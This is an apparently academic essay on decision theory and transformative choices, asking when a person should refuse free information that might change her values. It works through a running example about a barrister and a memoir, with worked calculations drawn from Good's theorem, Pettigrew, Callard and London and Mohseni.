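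A defender of present preferences can also advise Erik to keep his money. Erik wants to go on rides because he enjoys them, and that gives him no reason to go once he stops enjoying them. Pettigrew also describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando couldn't reverse the decision to sign up. He would like to do it, though he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Unlike Erik's desire for rides, his present concern for the people the charities help doesn't depend on his still having it at seventy. Erik's case shows that future tastes matter to choices about future enjoyment, but not that future ideals should override present ones.

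If future preferences decide, Judith should read the memoir, since the convert would rate life in the community at 90. But Paul's lobotomy example applies here too, because the memoir would have caused the convert's gladness. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a similar worry about "nudges", or ways of steering people's choices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people if the nudge leaves them better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can pass this test by changing the values people use to judge it.

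Because of the same weakness, the rule would justify any conversion that leaves the convert content. If Judith received memoirs from two communities, she should, under the rule, read the memoir from the community whose converts were happier, regardless of how they live or whom they harm. The rule would favor a cult with perfectly contented members over a monastery whose monks sometimes had doubts.

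Even gladness that comes from love can be a poor guide to whether a choice was the better one. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that will clear in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting. She strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love the child she has and prefer having that child to any other. Parfit says something similar about a fourteen-year-old who has a baby and gives it a bad start in life. It would have been better if she had waited and had a different child later, but if she loves her actual child, it isn't irrational for her not to regret having him.

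Sometimes future preferences can't settle a choice, because whichever option a person takes, she will later prefer the other. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would fall short of them, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

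### Adding up the selves

These objections show that future preferences shouldn't have sole authority, but they could still have some. Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and gives each a say. He takes a weighted average of their utilities, because the other selves could complain if the present self consulted only its own wants. He then maximises expected utility as usual, using the present self's beliefs rather than an average of all the selves' beliefs. Beliefs aim at the truth, so no other self could object to the present self using its best estimate.

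In the simplest case there is one present self and one future self, and past selves get no weight. If *w* is the weight on the present self, between 0 and 1, then

U(outcome) = *w* × present utility + (1 − *w*) × future utility

Suppose someone is deciding whether to become a parent and the utilities are these:

| | Present self | Future self in that life |
|---|---|---|
| Become a parent | 2 | 9 |
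| Stay childless | 6 | 5 |

The two figures on the right belong to different possible people. The 9 is how the parent would rate parenthood, and the 5 is how the same person, older and still childless, would rate childlessness. The weighted sums are:

- parenthood: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
- childlessness: 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + *w*

Let *w* be the weight on the present self's preferences. Only present preferences count when *w* is 1, and only future preferences count when it is 0. Parenthood scores 9 − 7*w* and childlessness scores 5 + *w*, so parenthood scores higher when *w* is below 0.5. With a weight of 0.3, parenthood scores 6.9 and childlessness 5.3. With a weight of 0.7, parenthood scores 4.1 and childlessness 5.7.

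For Judith, life in the community scores 10*w* + 90(1 − *w*). Life at the bar scores 50 whatever the weight, if she keeps valuing it as she does now. So she should read the memoir only if *w* is below 0.5. The chance that the memoir would convert her doesn't affect this threshold, because if it didn't, her life would still score 50.

The result then depends on how much weight each self gets. If each year of life counted equally and Judith had forty years ahead of her, her present self would have almost no say, and the rule would share the faults of letting future preferences decide. She could instead give less weight to selves whose values are further from her own. Pettigrew finds this attractive in some cases, such as that of a left-wing voter, who wouldn't have to defer to the right-winger she may become. But it brings back the chauvinism he wanted to avoid, since the convert would get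 little weight just because her values had changed.

Pettigrew admits that the formula does little more than make such questions precise. Judith can't use it to decide what to do about the memoir until she has picked a weight, and she has to pick it before reading, when she still cares about her clients. If the memoir converted her, she might well pick a different weight afterwards.

Pettigrew argues that the rule also has a technical problem, because it can rank two options differently depending on how finely one describes their outcomes. For example, it might rank adopting a child differently when "becoming a parent" is divided into "becoming the parent of an introvert" and "becoming the parent of an extrovert". He responds that one level of description must be the right one to use, but this leaves open which one.

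### Whether the selves' numbers are comparable

Adding utilities together assumes that both selves use the same scale. The unit is arbitrary, so halving all the parent's numbers doesn't change her preferences. But the 9 for parenthood becomes 4.5, and the weighted sum becomes 4.5 − 2.5*w*. Childlessness still scores 5 + *w*, so it now wins at every possible weight.

Economists face this difficulty when they compare different people, and Pettigrew notes that some philosophers think it arises just as much between one person's selves. One remedy he considers, the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This assumes that all selves care equally about the difference between their best and worst outcomes. If years of silence taught Judith to care only mildly about everything she wants, the rule would still treat her preferences as equal to a barrister's passionate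 ones.

Another approach is to find something that both selves care about equally and use it as a common unit. The difference between an ordinary day and a day with toothache might serve, since most changes of values leave people disliking toothache as much as before. This would work for many people who become parents, but not for a convert to a religion that taught her to welcome pain.

Rough comparisons may still be possible. If a new parent would give up her career to keep her child, while her earlier self only mildly preferred quiet evenings, it is hard to deny that the parent has more at stake. Such a comparison is enough when one self clearly cares much more, but it can't support a threshold as exact as 0.5. It also assumes that each self has preferences to compare. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) ask whether people facing transformative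 choices have any such preferences.

### Aspiring to values one does not yet grasp

In all three answers, Judith has one fixed set of values before reading and another afterwards. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values differently, through what she calls aspiration, the work of coming to care about something that one doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, someone signs up for a music appreciation class because she suspects that there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear. She doesn't value the music as a music lover does, but she cares enough to work at it for months, listening again when she is bored and trusting the teacher that a passage is worth attention.

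Callard asks how such work can be rational. If the student's new values followed from her old ones, she would be learning only what she already cared about, but if they didn't, it seems that she could have no reason to pursue them. Callard answers that aspirants act on reasons she calls proleptic, which anticipate a value and which they themselves regard as inadequate. The student may tell herself that she is listening to please her teacher, or to become a more cultured person. She knows that these aren't the right reasons to love music and hopes to replace them with better ones. She believes her later self will understand something that she doesn't, so she measures her progress by that self's standards.

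Aspiration differs from converting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. The convert feels that she has no choice, and her reasons for the new life come with the new outlook. An aspirant has some reason from the start, brings about much of the change herself, and can notice along the way that she was mistaken about what there was to find. She doesn't have to stake everything on one decision, because her values and her understanding of them grow together. Many parents begin to care about a child in this way long before the birth. Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, is close to being an aspirant. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he could come to do so by spending time with a friend who has the balance right.

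Callard's account has different implications for Judith depending on what she already feels. Suppose she has begun sitting in an empty church between hearings, and suspects that the silence there offers something she is missing. Then reading the memoir slowly, arguing with it and trying an hour of silence a day could be part of aspiring to a contemplative life. But in the original case she has no such suspicion. She foresees only that one evening's reading would leave her with new values, and she wouldn't have worked towards them. Callard's account then gives her no reason to read the memoir, but it doesn't show that she must refuse it.

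The account is weakest where the value might be an illusion. A recruit to a cult can also seem to glimpse something important, work hard to understand it and defer to a future self he expects to be wiser. Callard can say that the recruit is mistaken because there is nothing to grasp, whereas music really is worth loving. But the recruit can't know this at the beginning, and if the cult is persuasive, he may not know it at the end. Someone who doubts that some values are objectively better than others will also find it hard to say why the later self understands more, rather than simply wanting different things. Even if Judith feels drawn to the silence, she has to judge whether she is beginning to see something worthwhile or just being influenced by the community.

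## When free information is worse than none

Suppose Judith decides that the memoir would merely influence her, and chooses to go by her present values. Refusing to read it could still be a mistake by those values, because it may contain facts that would help her act on them. If her values were certain to stay the same and a few other assumptions held, she could not expect to do worse by reading first. This follows from Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

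### Why looking first doesn't hurt

To see how the proof works, suppose Judith faces a decision that the memoir bears on. A new legal-aid office has offered her a post. If its funding is secure, she could defend far more people there than she does now. If not, the office will close within months and she will have given up her practice for nothing. She could also stay in chambers or join the community. The memoir's author used to be a trustee of the office, and the last chapter reveals whether the funding is secure. Judith thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. On a new scale, her present values give these numbers:

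| | Funding secure | Funding not secure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the post | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: stay in chambers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: join the community | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Judith chooses without reading, she stays in chambers and gets 6. If she reads first and her values don't change, she takes the post when the news is good, for 10, and stays in chambers when it is bad, for 6. Since she thinks good and bad news equally likely, she expects 8, so the last chapter is worth 2 to her.

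Good's proof shows that this difference is never negative. Let p(*e*) be the agent's credence that the information will be *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) the expected utility of act *a* given *e*.

1. An act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities given each possible result, or Σ p(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*). An agent choosing now takes the act with the highest average. Call that act *a*\*. The value of choosing now is the maximum of the averages.
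2. An agent that learns *e* first will take whichever act is best given *e*. It doesn't yet know which *e* it will learn, so the value of learning first is Σ p(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*), where the maximum is over acts. This is an average of maxima.
3. Given any particular *e*, the best act is at least as good as *a*\*, because *a*\* is still available.
4. So the average of the maxima is at least as high as the average for *a*\*, which is the maximum of the averages.

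Learning is strictly better than not learning if some result that the agent thinks possible would make another act better than *a*\*. Otherwise the two are worth the same.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare someone offered free information to a government that wants to maximise total national income. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each of the fifty states the regime that works best there. Choosing state by state can't lower the total, because the government could still give every state the national regime.

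Good's result concerns what an agent can expect beforehand, so Judith might still learn something true but misleading and choose worse than if she had not learned it. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in unpublished notes in the 1920s, before Good's paper.

### What the proof takes for granted

Besides requiring free information, the proof rests on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms makes explicit:

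- The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will still do so after learning. Skyrms contrasts this with a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization. That means its new credence in any claim will equal its old credence in that claim given what it has learned. A prisoner can't be certain of this if he believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.
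- Looking doesn't affect the options. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is.
- The possible results are mutually exclusive, so that learning one rules out the others.
- The agent has the same utility function before and after learning.

Skyrms uses a single utility function for both the informed and the uninformed choice. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* states this assumption explicitly and sets aside transformative experiences, in which it may fail. Step 2 of the proof depends on the assumption. After learning, an agent chooses the act that is best by its utilities at that time. That act achieves the maximum used in step 2 if the agent's utilities are the same as before. Otherwise, it may score lower by the utilities the agent had before learning, and the average of the maxima then overstates what learning is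 worth.

Philosophers also dispute the other assumptions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to sixty positions. A glance narrows these to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at 53, you can't rule out 52 or 54, so two of the three remaining positions are even although the true one is odd. A glance is therefore always misleading about whether the position is odd or even. Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. You would decline both bets before looking but buy the losing one afterwards. Since you can foresee this, you shouldn't look.

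The possible results overlap here, which violates the fourth assumption. The example only works if people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is, because someone who knew that the glance had left 52, 53 and 54 open could work out that the answer was 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that their account of perception is controversial, but they think a supposed platitude such as "look for free before you leap" shouldn't depend on rejecting that account.

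Their other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Many people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Nobody who maximises expected utility has both preferences. Someone with both can foresee that partial news about the draw would make them willing to reverse one of these choices, and may prefer to make that choice without the news.

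Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as evidence about things the act doesn't cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable experimenter predicted that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms supposes that the experimenter first offers a peek inside the opaque box and remains as accurate with people who get this offer. The evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse, because after peeking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque one was empty.

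None of these people has to want anything different after learning. Judith could satisfy all the other assumptions and still have a reason to refuse.

### When the memoir might convert her

Suppose Judith thinks there is a chance *p* that reading the memoir would convert her, whatever the last chapter reveals about the funding. As a convert she would join the community, which is worth 0 by her present values. The value of reading is then

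8 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 8(1 − *p*)

Reading is worth 8(1 − *p*) and not reading is still worth 6, so Judith should refuse if *p* is greater than 0.25. With the credence of 0.7 that she took from the earlier visitors, reading is worth only 2.4. With a credence of 0.1 it is worth 7.2, and she should read despite the risk. This holds even if the memoir is entirely accurate and Judith reasons flawlessly before and after she reads it.

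More generally, an agent can value an offer of information by predicting which act it would choose after each possible result. It then scores those acts by its present utilities:

V(learning) = Σ p(*e*) × EU(the act I would choose after *e* | *e*)

If the agent isn't sure which act it would choose after a given result, it averages over the acts it might choose. It should refuse the information if V(learning) is lower than the value of choosing now.

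The gain from better beliefs is the average of the maxima minus the value of choosing now, which for Judith is 8 − 6 = 2. The expected loss from different aims is the average of the maxima minus V(learning), which for her is 8 − 8(1 − *p*) = 8*p*. She should refuse the information when the loss exceeds the gain.

A change of values counts as a loss only if it leads the agent to act in ways that are worse by her present utilities. If the memoir made Judith love silence but did not change her choices about her work, the loss would be zero, unless she cares now about what she will love later. Information that has no bearing on her decision brings no gain, so any chance of a harmful change justifies refusing it. If the last chapter were about beekeeping, for example, she should leave the memoir unread at any *p* above zero.

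Whether Judith should refuse also depends on which news would make conversion possible. Suppose the memoir could convert her only if the news about the funding was good, perhaps because relief would make her receptive. If converted, she would always lose the 10 she would have got from the post, so she should refuse if the overall chance of conversion was above 0.2. If the memoir could convert her only when the news was bad, she would lose 6, and the threshold would be one in three.

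### Why use present utilities?

The rule gives no weight to the preferences Judith would have as a convert. Suppose she would then rate life in the community at 12, on a scale comparable to her present one. If the rule used that rating for the case in which she converts, reading would be worth 8(1 − *p*) + 12*p*, or 8 + 4*p*. This is more than 6 for every *p*, so she should never refuse.

Good's theorem can't settle whether to use an agent's present or later utilities when learning would change them. Good evaluates learning from the standpoint of the agent who has not yet learned, which may seem to favour the present utilities. But in his setting the agent has only one utility function, so he never had to choose between an earlier and a later one. Anyone who uses the present utilities here is taking a side in the dispute over whose preferences should count.

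The rule also protects terrible goals. Under it, a slave owner who cares only about wealth and rank should not read a fugitive's memoir if the memoir would replace those goals and lead him to free the people he holds.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Neth shows that an agent can be rationally required to refuse free information even if its utilities never change. In one example, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann may bet on the second toss. A bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so she should decline both. Ann can see the first toss before deciding. She knows that it is irrelevant to the second, but she has some credence ε that seeing it would make her commit the gambler's fallacy. She would then be 90% confident of tails after seeing heads, and of heads after seeing tails, and would make a bet that, by her present credences, loses 50 cents on average. The expected value of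 looking is therefore −ε/2 dollars, compared with 0 for not looking.

The first toss can't help Ann in that example, so Neth gives another in which it can. The coin now has an unknown bias, and seeing heads should raise Ann's credence in a second head to two thirds. She can bet on either side at two levels of risk. A small bet wins or loses $1, while a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she makes the small bet on whichever side came up first, with an expected gain of a third of a dollar. If she overreacts and becomes extremely confident, she makes the large bet, which by her present lights loses $2 on average. (Neth sets her inflated confidence at exactly 90%, but the two bets then tie, so it has to be slightly higher.) The value of looking is

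(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is greater than one in seven, so Ann should then refuse information that she could have used.

Even if Ann in fact updates perfectly every time, she has a reason to refuse the information because she isn't certain that she will. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. Anyone might have a stroke, and psychologists have found that people often neglect prior probabilities when they interpret evidence. An agent that was certain it updated perfectly could also never learn from evidence that it didn't.

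Neth proves that for any agent with such doubts, free information has negative value for some set of options. The proof assumes that outcomes can have a full range of utilities, and that the agent's departures from conditionalization aren't clues to which act is best, as they would be if the agent were clairvoyant. Under the second assumption, the doubts never raise the value of information, but they don't always make it negative. For example, if ε is one in ten, Ann should still look at the biased coin.

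Neth uses this to explain some familiar practices. Teachers grade essays without names because they may otherwise give too much weight to a student's earlier marks. Investors avoid checking their portfolios daily because they might react to fluctuations they would now dismiss as noise. And people can reasonably refuse to listen to a manipulator even if everything he says is true.

Judith's rule has the same structure as Ann's, since each woman predicts her later choice and judges it by her present standards. But Ann has a further defence. If she bet on tails because of the gambler's fallacy, she would be making a mistake about coins, and she could recognise it without changing what she wants. Judith may lack this defence, because a convert who prefers silence to defending strangers need not have made any mistake about the facts.

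The memoir could threaten Judith in both ways. Its moving but unrepresentative stories might persuade her that defence barristers do almost no good. She would then leave the bar while still caring about accused people. She could refuse the memoir for this reason even if she thought her future preferences should have priority, since a convert also has reason to avoid false beliefs about her clients.

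### Foreseeing a change in one's own preferences

*Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) is mostly about a researcher who gathers information for a decision-maker with different priorities. In an extension, the two are the same person, whose preferences may change between learning and deciding.

Suppose a woman is deciding how much to save each month. The right amount depends on her future pension and her father's health, neither of which she knows. In the model, the ideal decision is a weighted sum of these two attributes, and the weights represent how much she cares about each. Her loss is the square of the distance between her decision and the ideal one. She has a fixed number of tests to divide between the attributes, and she learns more about whichever one she tests more. After the tests but before she decides, her weight on the second attribute, her father's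 health, is multiplied by *c* with probability *p*.

A naive agent ignores the possible change and divides her tests as if her weights were fixed. A sophisticated agent foresees it and tests the second attribute less, or no more, than the naive one does. She avoids learning about it altogether if and only if

√*p* × (*c* − 1) ≥ 1

If the change is certain, she avoids it when her weight will at least double. If the probability is one in four, her weight has to at least triple.

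A simplified case shows where this condition comes from. Suppose the tests would reveal her father's health exactly. If she remains ignorant, she doesn't adjust for it, and her decision misses her present ideal by some amount *x*. If she learns the truth and her preferences stay the same, she adjusts by *x* and meets that ideal. If her preferences change, she adjusts by *c* times *x* and misses by (*c* − 1)*x*. The loss is the square of the miss, so the expected loss is *p*(*c* − 1)²*x*² if she learns and *x*² if she doesn't. Learning is no better than ignorance once *p*(*c* − 1)² reaches 1, which is the same condition. If she will come to care less about her father's health, so that *c* is below 1, she will react too weakly to the news. This is still better than not reacting, so she never avoids the news entirely.

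The woman's earlier and later selves both care about her father, and they agree on whether bad news should make her save more or less. Her earlier self can still want her later self not to know, because the later self would change her savings too much. So an agent can have reason to avoid information even if the change she foresees only strengthens a concern she already has.

But in this model her preferences change whether or not she learns anything. Benkert and colleagues give losing a job, falling ill and succumbing to temptation as possible causes. Ignorance helps because it deprives her later self of news to overreact to, and without news her two selves would make the same decision.

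Judith can't protect her goals in that way, because as a convert she would join the community whatever she knew about the legal-aid office. If she had the same chance *p* of converting whether or not she read the memoir, reading would be worth 8(1 − *p*) and not reading 6(1 − *p*), so she should read it. Her case for refusing depends on how much reading would raise that chance. If she has a one in five chance of converting without reading it, not reading is worth 4.8, and she should refuse only if reading would raise the chance above 0.4.

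Benkert and colleagues also compare how well the two agents do when they divide their tests differently. The sophisticated agent does better by the initial preferences. She also does better by the preferences she has when she decides if *c* is below 1. If *c* is above 1, the naive agent does better by those later preferences, because she has learned more about something that may now matter more to her. The economists don't choose between the two standards, but they suggest that the initial preferences seem more appropriate when the change comes from temptation, and the later ones when it comes from illness or parenthood.

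### Using an answer without learning it

Ahmed and Salow think that a similar principle survives the objections to Good's theorem. They argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can often do this by learning the answer, but there are other ways. For example, a gambler could program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever finding out which metal it is. Having this option can't make her worse off, because she could also program the computer to make the same bet in either case.

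This could free Judith from choosing between 6 and 8(1 − *p*). She could ask a trusted friend to read the last chapter and then accept the post for her if the funding is secure, or decline it if not. She would then expect the full 8 without reading the memoir. Ann could likewise leave instructions to place the small bet on whichever side of the biased coin comes up first, which would remove the risk that she overreacts.

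The method works only if Judith knows which question to ask, so she would miss useful facts that she hasn't thought to ask about. It also requires the friend to follow her instructions even if the memoir converts the friend. And it doesn't protect her if the answer itself would change her values. If news of secure funding would somehow do that, finding herself with a new job would reveal the news to her.

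### A spoiled crime novel

Free information can also make someone worse off by spoiling one of the options. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adapts an example from Bradley and Steele. You can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel because you like suspense. Before choosing, you can read a summary of the novel's plot that names the villain. Reading it would spoil the suspense, and you would then prefer the biography. So you rationally prefer to choose without reading the summary.

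Suppose the novel is worth 10 to you unspoiled and 3 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. You get 10 if you choose without reading the summary and 6 if you read it first. Reading it doesn't change your final values, since you like suspense as much as before, and even by those values the biography is then the right choice. This differs from Judith's case, where the options keep their value and she makes a worse choice among them.

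The example shows how the proof can go wrong when it treats learning a fact as only adding that fact to one's beliefs. Your enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, whoever it is, so you can suppose that the butler did it and still expect to enjoy the novel, as long as you don't also suppose that you know it. Reading the summary would teach you both that the butler did it and that you know he did, and the second fact ruins the suspense. Schwarz points out that adding this knowledge to the possible results creates another problem, because each result then implies that you already know the villain, and the results no longer cover the case in which you don't.

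A defender of Good's theorem can reply that the summary isn't really free, because reading a novel unspoiled is a different act from reading it spoiled, and the summary removes the first option. That seems right if free information must leave the available outcomes unchanged. But this defence narrows the theorem considerably, since people often care about what it is like to do something without knowing how it will turn out. It also means that information isn't necessarily free just because it requires no money or time.

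The memoir might spoil Judith's career in the same way. Suppose it describes the petty rituals of the courtroom so well that she could never again sit through a trial without noticing them. She would still want accused people to get a proper defence, and she might stay at the bar for their sake, but she would enjoy the work less. If she fears this, a guarantee that her final goals would survive wouldn't persuade her to read the memoir.

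## Finding out what one values and coming to value something else

So far Judith has known exactly how much she values each outcome, and has been unsure only about facts and whether she would convert. Few people know their own values that well. Someone who has never defended a child may not know how much she would care about that work, but she can find out by trying it. What she learns will change the numbers in her utility function, yet refusing to learn it would seem foolish.

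### Estimating one's own utilities

In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out that standard decision theory lets new information change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. They treat an unknown utility like any other unknown quantity in statistics. A person begins with an estimate and corrects it as she gains experience.

Suppose a month of ordinary defence work is worth 7 to Judith. She has never worked in the youth court, and thinks a month there is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3 to her, so her estimate is 6. If she had one month left before retirement, she should stick to ordinary work. But suppose she has ten months left, and one month in the youth court would show her which value is right. She would stay if the work turned out to be worth 9, and otherwise go back to ordinary work, worth 7. She expects 6 from the trial month and an average of 8 from each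 of the other nine, which makes 78. Never trying would give her 70. The trial is worthwhile whenever she has more than two months left.

Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe early exploration as an investment in information in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*. Exploration may take more than one month, because a single month can be unrepresentative. Suppose Judith would enjoy her first month with probability 0.9 if the work is worth 9 to her, and 0.3 if it is worth 3. If she enjoys it, her credence that the work is worth 9 should rise from a half to three quarters, and her estimate of its value from 6 to 7.5. That is enough for her to stay for now, though the work could still be worth only 3 to her.

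Cyert and DeGroot also connect fixed utilities with the Allais paradox, the earlier example of the sure million and the gamble on five million. This connection is less convincing, because someone learns nothing about her taste for money between answering the first question and the second.

The youth court calculation assumes that the trial month reveals a value Judith already had. The work might instead make her fond of young defendants, so that she comes to care about something she didn't care about before. She would report a 9 in either case. She can therefore learn from experience what she values now without learning whether she discovered that value or acquired it.

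### The arborist, the baker and the orange

People can also learn about their values by thinking harder about their options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) begins with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. Each sees two options, sharing the orange somehow or fighting for all of it. They assume that whatever one gains the other loses, and neither expects to do better by sharing than by fighting.

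Then they consider what they want the orange for. The arborist wants the seeds, to propagate a rare tree, and the baker wants the zest from the rind. "Sharing" can therefore mean at least two arrangements. Both do better than they expected from sharing if the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, and worse if they divide it the other way round. Now that they can tell these arrangements apart, they can choose the better one.

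London and Mohseni call this step a refinement. The agent splits an option she had considered only as a whole, such as sharing the orange, into more specific, mutually exclusive versions. If she suspects she has overlooked some options altogether, she can treat "something I haven't thought of" as an option and refine it in the same way.

The arborist may seem to have learned about oranges and not about her values, since she presumably wanted to grow trees from the beginning. London and Mohseni argue that refining one's values is more than gathering facts because of what it does in conflicts. Extra information can leave a player in a game worse off, whereas they prove that, under certain conditions, refinement tends to turn a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain. But their mathematics represents only that an option has been split and that the agent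 rates the parts differently. It doesn't represent whether she learned something about the orange or about herself, so it can't by itself show that she learned about herself.

### Why choosing a version beats accepting the average

Suppose Judith's chambers offer her a year's leave. She rates it at 5 and carrying on as usual at 4, but she has thought of the year only as time away from court. On reflection, she sees that she could spend it running a free legal clinic, which she rates at 8, or resting in silence in the country, which she rates at 2. If she had taken the leave without thinking, she would have been equally likely to do either, so her original 5 was the average of the two. Now she can choose the clinic and get 8.

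Before she thinks about it, of course, Judith doesn't know which versions she will find or how she will rate them. London and Mohseni require only that her present rating of the option equal the rating she expects to give it after refining it. They call this the refinement reflection principle. For an option *A* that splits into two versions, it says

U₀(*A*) = E[*q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂]

Here U₀(*A*) is her present rating of the option, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the ratings she will give its two versions. The number *q* is the probability she will then give to the first version, supposing she takes the option without choosing between them. E is the average over all the results she thinks her reflection might have.

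The condition is plausible for the same reason as its counterpart for beliefs. If Judith expected that thinking about the leave would on average raise her rating to 6, she would already have grounds to rate it at 6. The condition still allows her rating to depend on what she finds. She might think it equally likely that the versions will turn out to be worth 9 and 5, or 4 and 2. With equal weights, the leave would be worth 7 in the first case and 3 in the second, which still averages 5. But she would choose the version worth 9 in the first case, and the best she could do in the second is 4. So she expects 6.5 if she thinks before choosing, even though there is an even chance that her rating of the leave will fall.

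London and Mohseni prove that refining an option that currently looks best always has positive expected value under these conditions. The proof is short:

1. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and strictly larger if they differ and both have some weight.
2. The agent thinks that the two versions might differ in value. So the rating she expects to give the better version is higher than the rating she expects to give the option as a whole.
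3. By the reflection principle, the rating she expects to give the option as a whole is her present rating of it.
4. So she expects the best act available after refining to be worth more than the best act available now.

"Value" in this theorem means the utility of the best available act. Elsewhere in the paper, London and Mohseni define another quantity, an act's utility multiplied by the probability that the agent performs it. By that measure, Judith's reflection would look like a loss. If her probability of taking the leave is *p*, the undivided leave scores 5*p*, while the clinic scores 8 × *p*/2, or 4*p*. The proof doesn't use this measure, which would be a poor guide to choice because it penalises an option merely for being described in more detail.

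The reasoning resembles Good's argument for free information, with versions of an act in place of possible pieces of evidence. It also has a similar limit, because Judith must be able to choose the version she prefers. If the local council decided whether she could run a clinic, knowing that the clinic was worth 8 wouldn't let her choose it.

Thinking also takes time, which the basic theorem does not account for. London and Mohseni add a version in which each round of refinement takes away a fixed amount of utility and adds less than the round before. The agent should continue until she expects the next round to take away more than it adds. If Judith has to answer her chambers by this evening, she may do best to stop after distinguishing two ways of spending the year.

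### When values conflict

Reflection can also help someone who doesn't know how to weigh one value against another. Suppose Judith could move in with her sister. She would have more company but less independence, and she can't say how much of one she would give up for the other. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work London and Mohseni discuss, treated inquiry into conflicting values as a search for their relative weights. But if her sister's house has a separate flat, living there might give Judith more company and more independence than she has now. She could then choose it without weighing the two values against each other.

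There may be no option that is best by both values. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma if the agent thinks a version of one option could be best by both. A person who must either break a promise or leave someone in danger may find that every version of each option has the same fault as the original.

Refinement, or distinguishing between parts of a good, can also ease conflicts between people. Suppose an arborist wants an orange's seeds and a baker wants its rind. If they cut the orange in half, each gets half of what they want, but if they separate the fruit from the rind, each gets all of it. In London and Mohseni's model of bargaining, the expected gains from refinement are largest when the two parties' priorities are exact opposites. When both care about the parts in the same proportions, as two arborists who want the seeds would, refinement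 gives them nothing to trade. These results assume that both parties know how the situation has changed and that each knows the other knows it.

London and Mohseni conclude that people, institutions and AI systems that are uncertain of their objectives should treat their present utilities as provisional. This might seem to imply that Judith should treat her attachment to defending people as provisional too, and read the memoir.

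### Why this gives no reason to accept replacement

London and Mohseni say that their results are distinct from the problems raised by transformative experiences, because refinement specifies more precisely what an agent already endorses. Their proof needs this restriction because step 4 uses the agent's later ratings to measure what she gains, and she has to accept that measure beforehand. She can accept it if the later ratings are better estimates of what she already cares about, but she may have no reason to if they come from new values.

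Suppose the memoir describes both a legal clinic and a year of silence, and so would help Judith think about her year's leave. If it leaves her values intact, she will rate the clinic at 8 and the silence at 2, and if it converts her, she will reverse those ratings. Her two ratings average 5 in either case, so the equation in the reflection principle holds exactly. In either case she will also choose an option she rates at 8, so the value of reading in the theorem's calculation is 8, however likely the memoir is to convert her.

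By her present values, though, the convert would choose the version worth 2. If *p* is the chance of conversion, reading is worth

8(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 8 − 6*p*

This is less than 5 if *p* is above one half. At Judith's credence of 0.7, reading is worth 3.8, so she would do better to take the leave without reading anything and see how it turns out.

A change of values can satisfy the equation and still be a replacement, because the equation compares only the sizes of the earlier and later ratings. Judith has to decide whether the later ratings deserve her trust before she can use the theorem.

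### Signs that values are being replaced

One sign is that Judith can predict the direction of the change. London and Mohseni relate their condition to a principle that the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson call preference awareness reflection. London and Mohseni summarise it as requiring that agents not expect their rankings of options to change as they become aware of more possibilities. The argument for the principle is that your later self would differ from you only in being aware of more, so you have no reason to distrust her. If you foresee that she will prefer *b* to *a*, you should prefer *b* already. The argument no longer holds if something else will also affect you, such as a mind-altering drug.

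Judith foresees that the memoir would make her rank silence above the bar, but she doesn't rank it higher now. Either she should change her ranking now, or she doesn't regard the convert she would become as herself with a wider view. We can't tell which from the prediction alone. An unpredictable change isn't necessarily a refinement either. If a drug rearranged people's values at random, they couldn't predict the direction of the change, but they wouldn't be learning what they valued.

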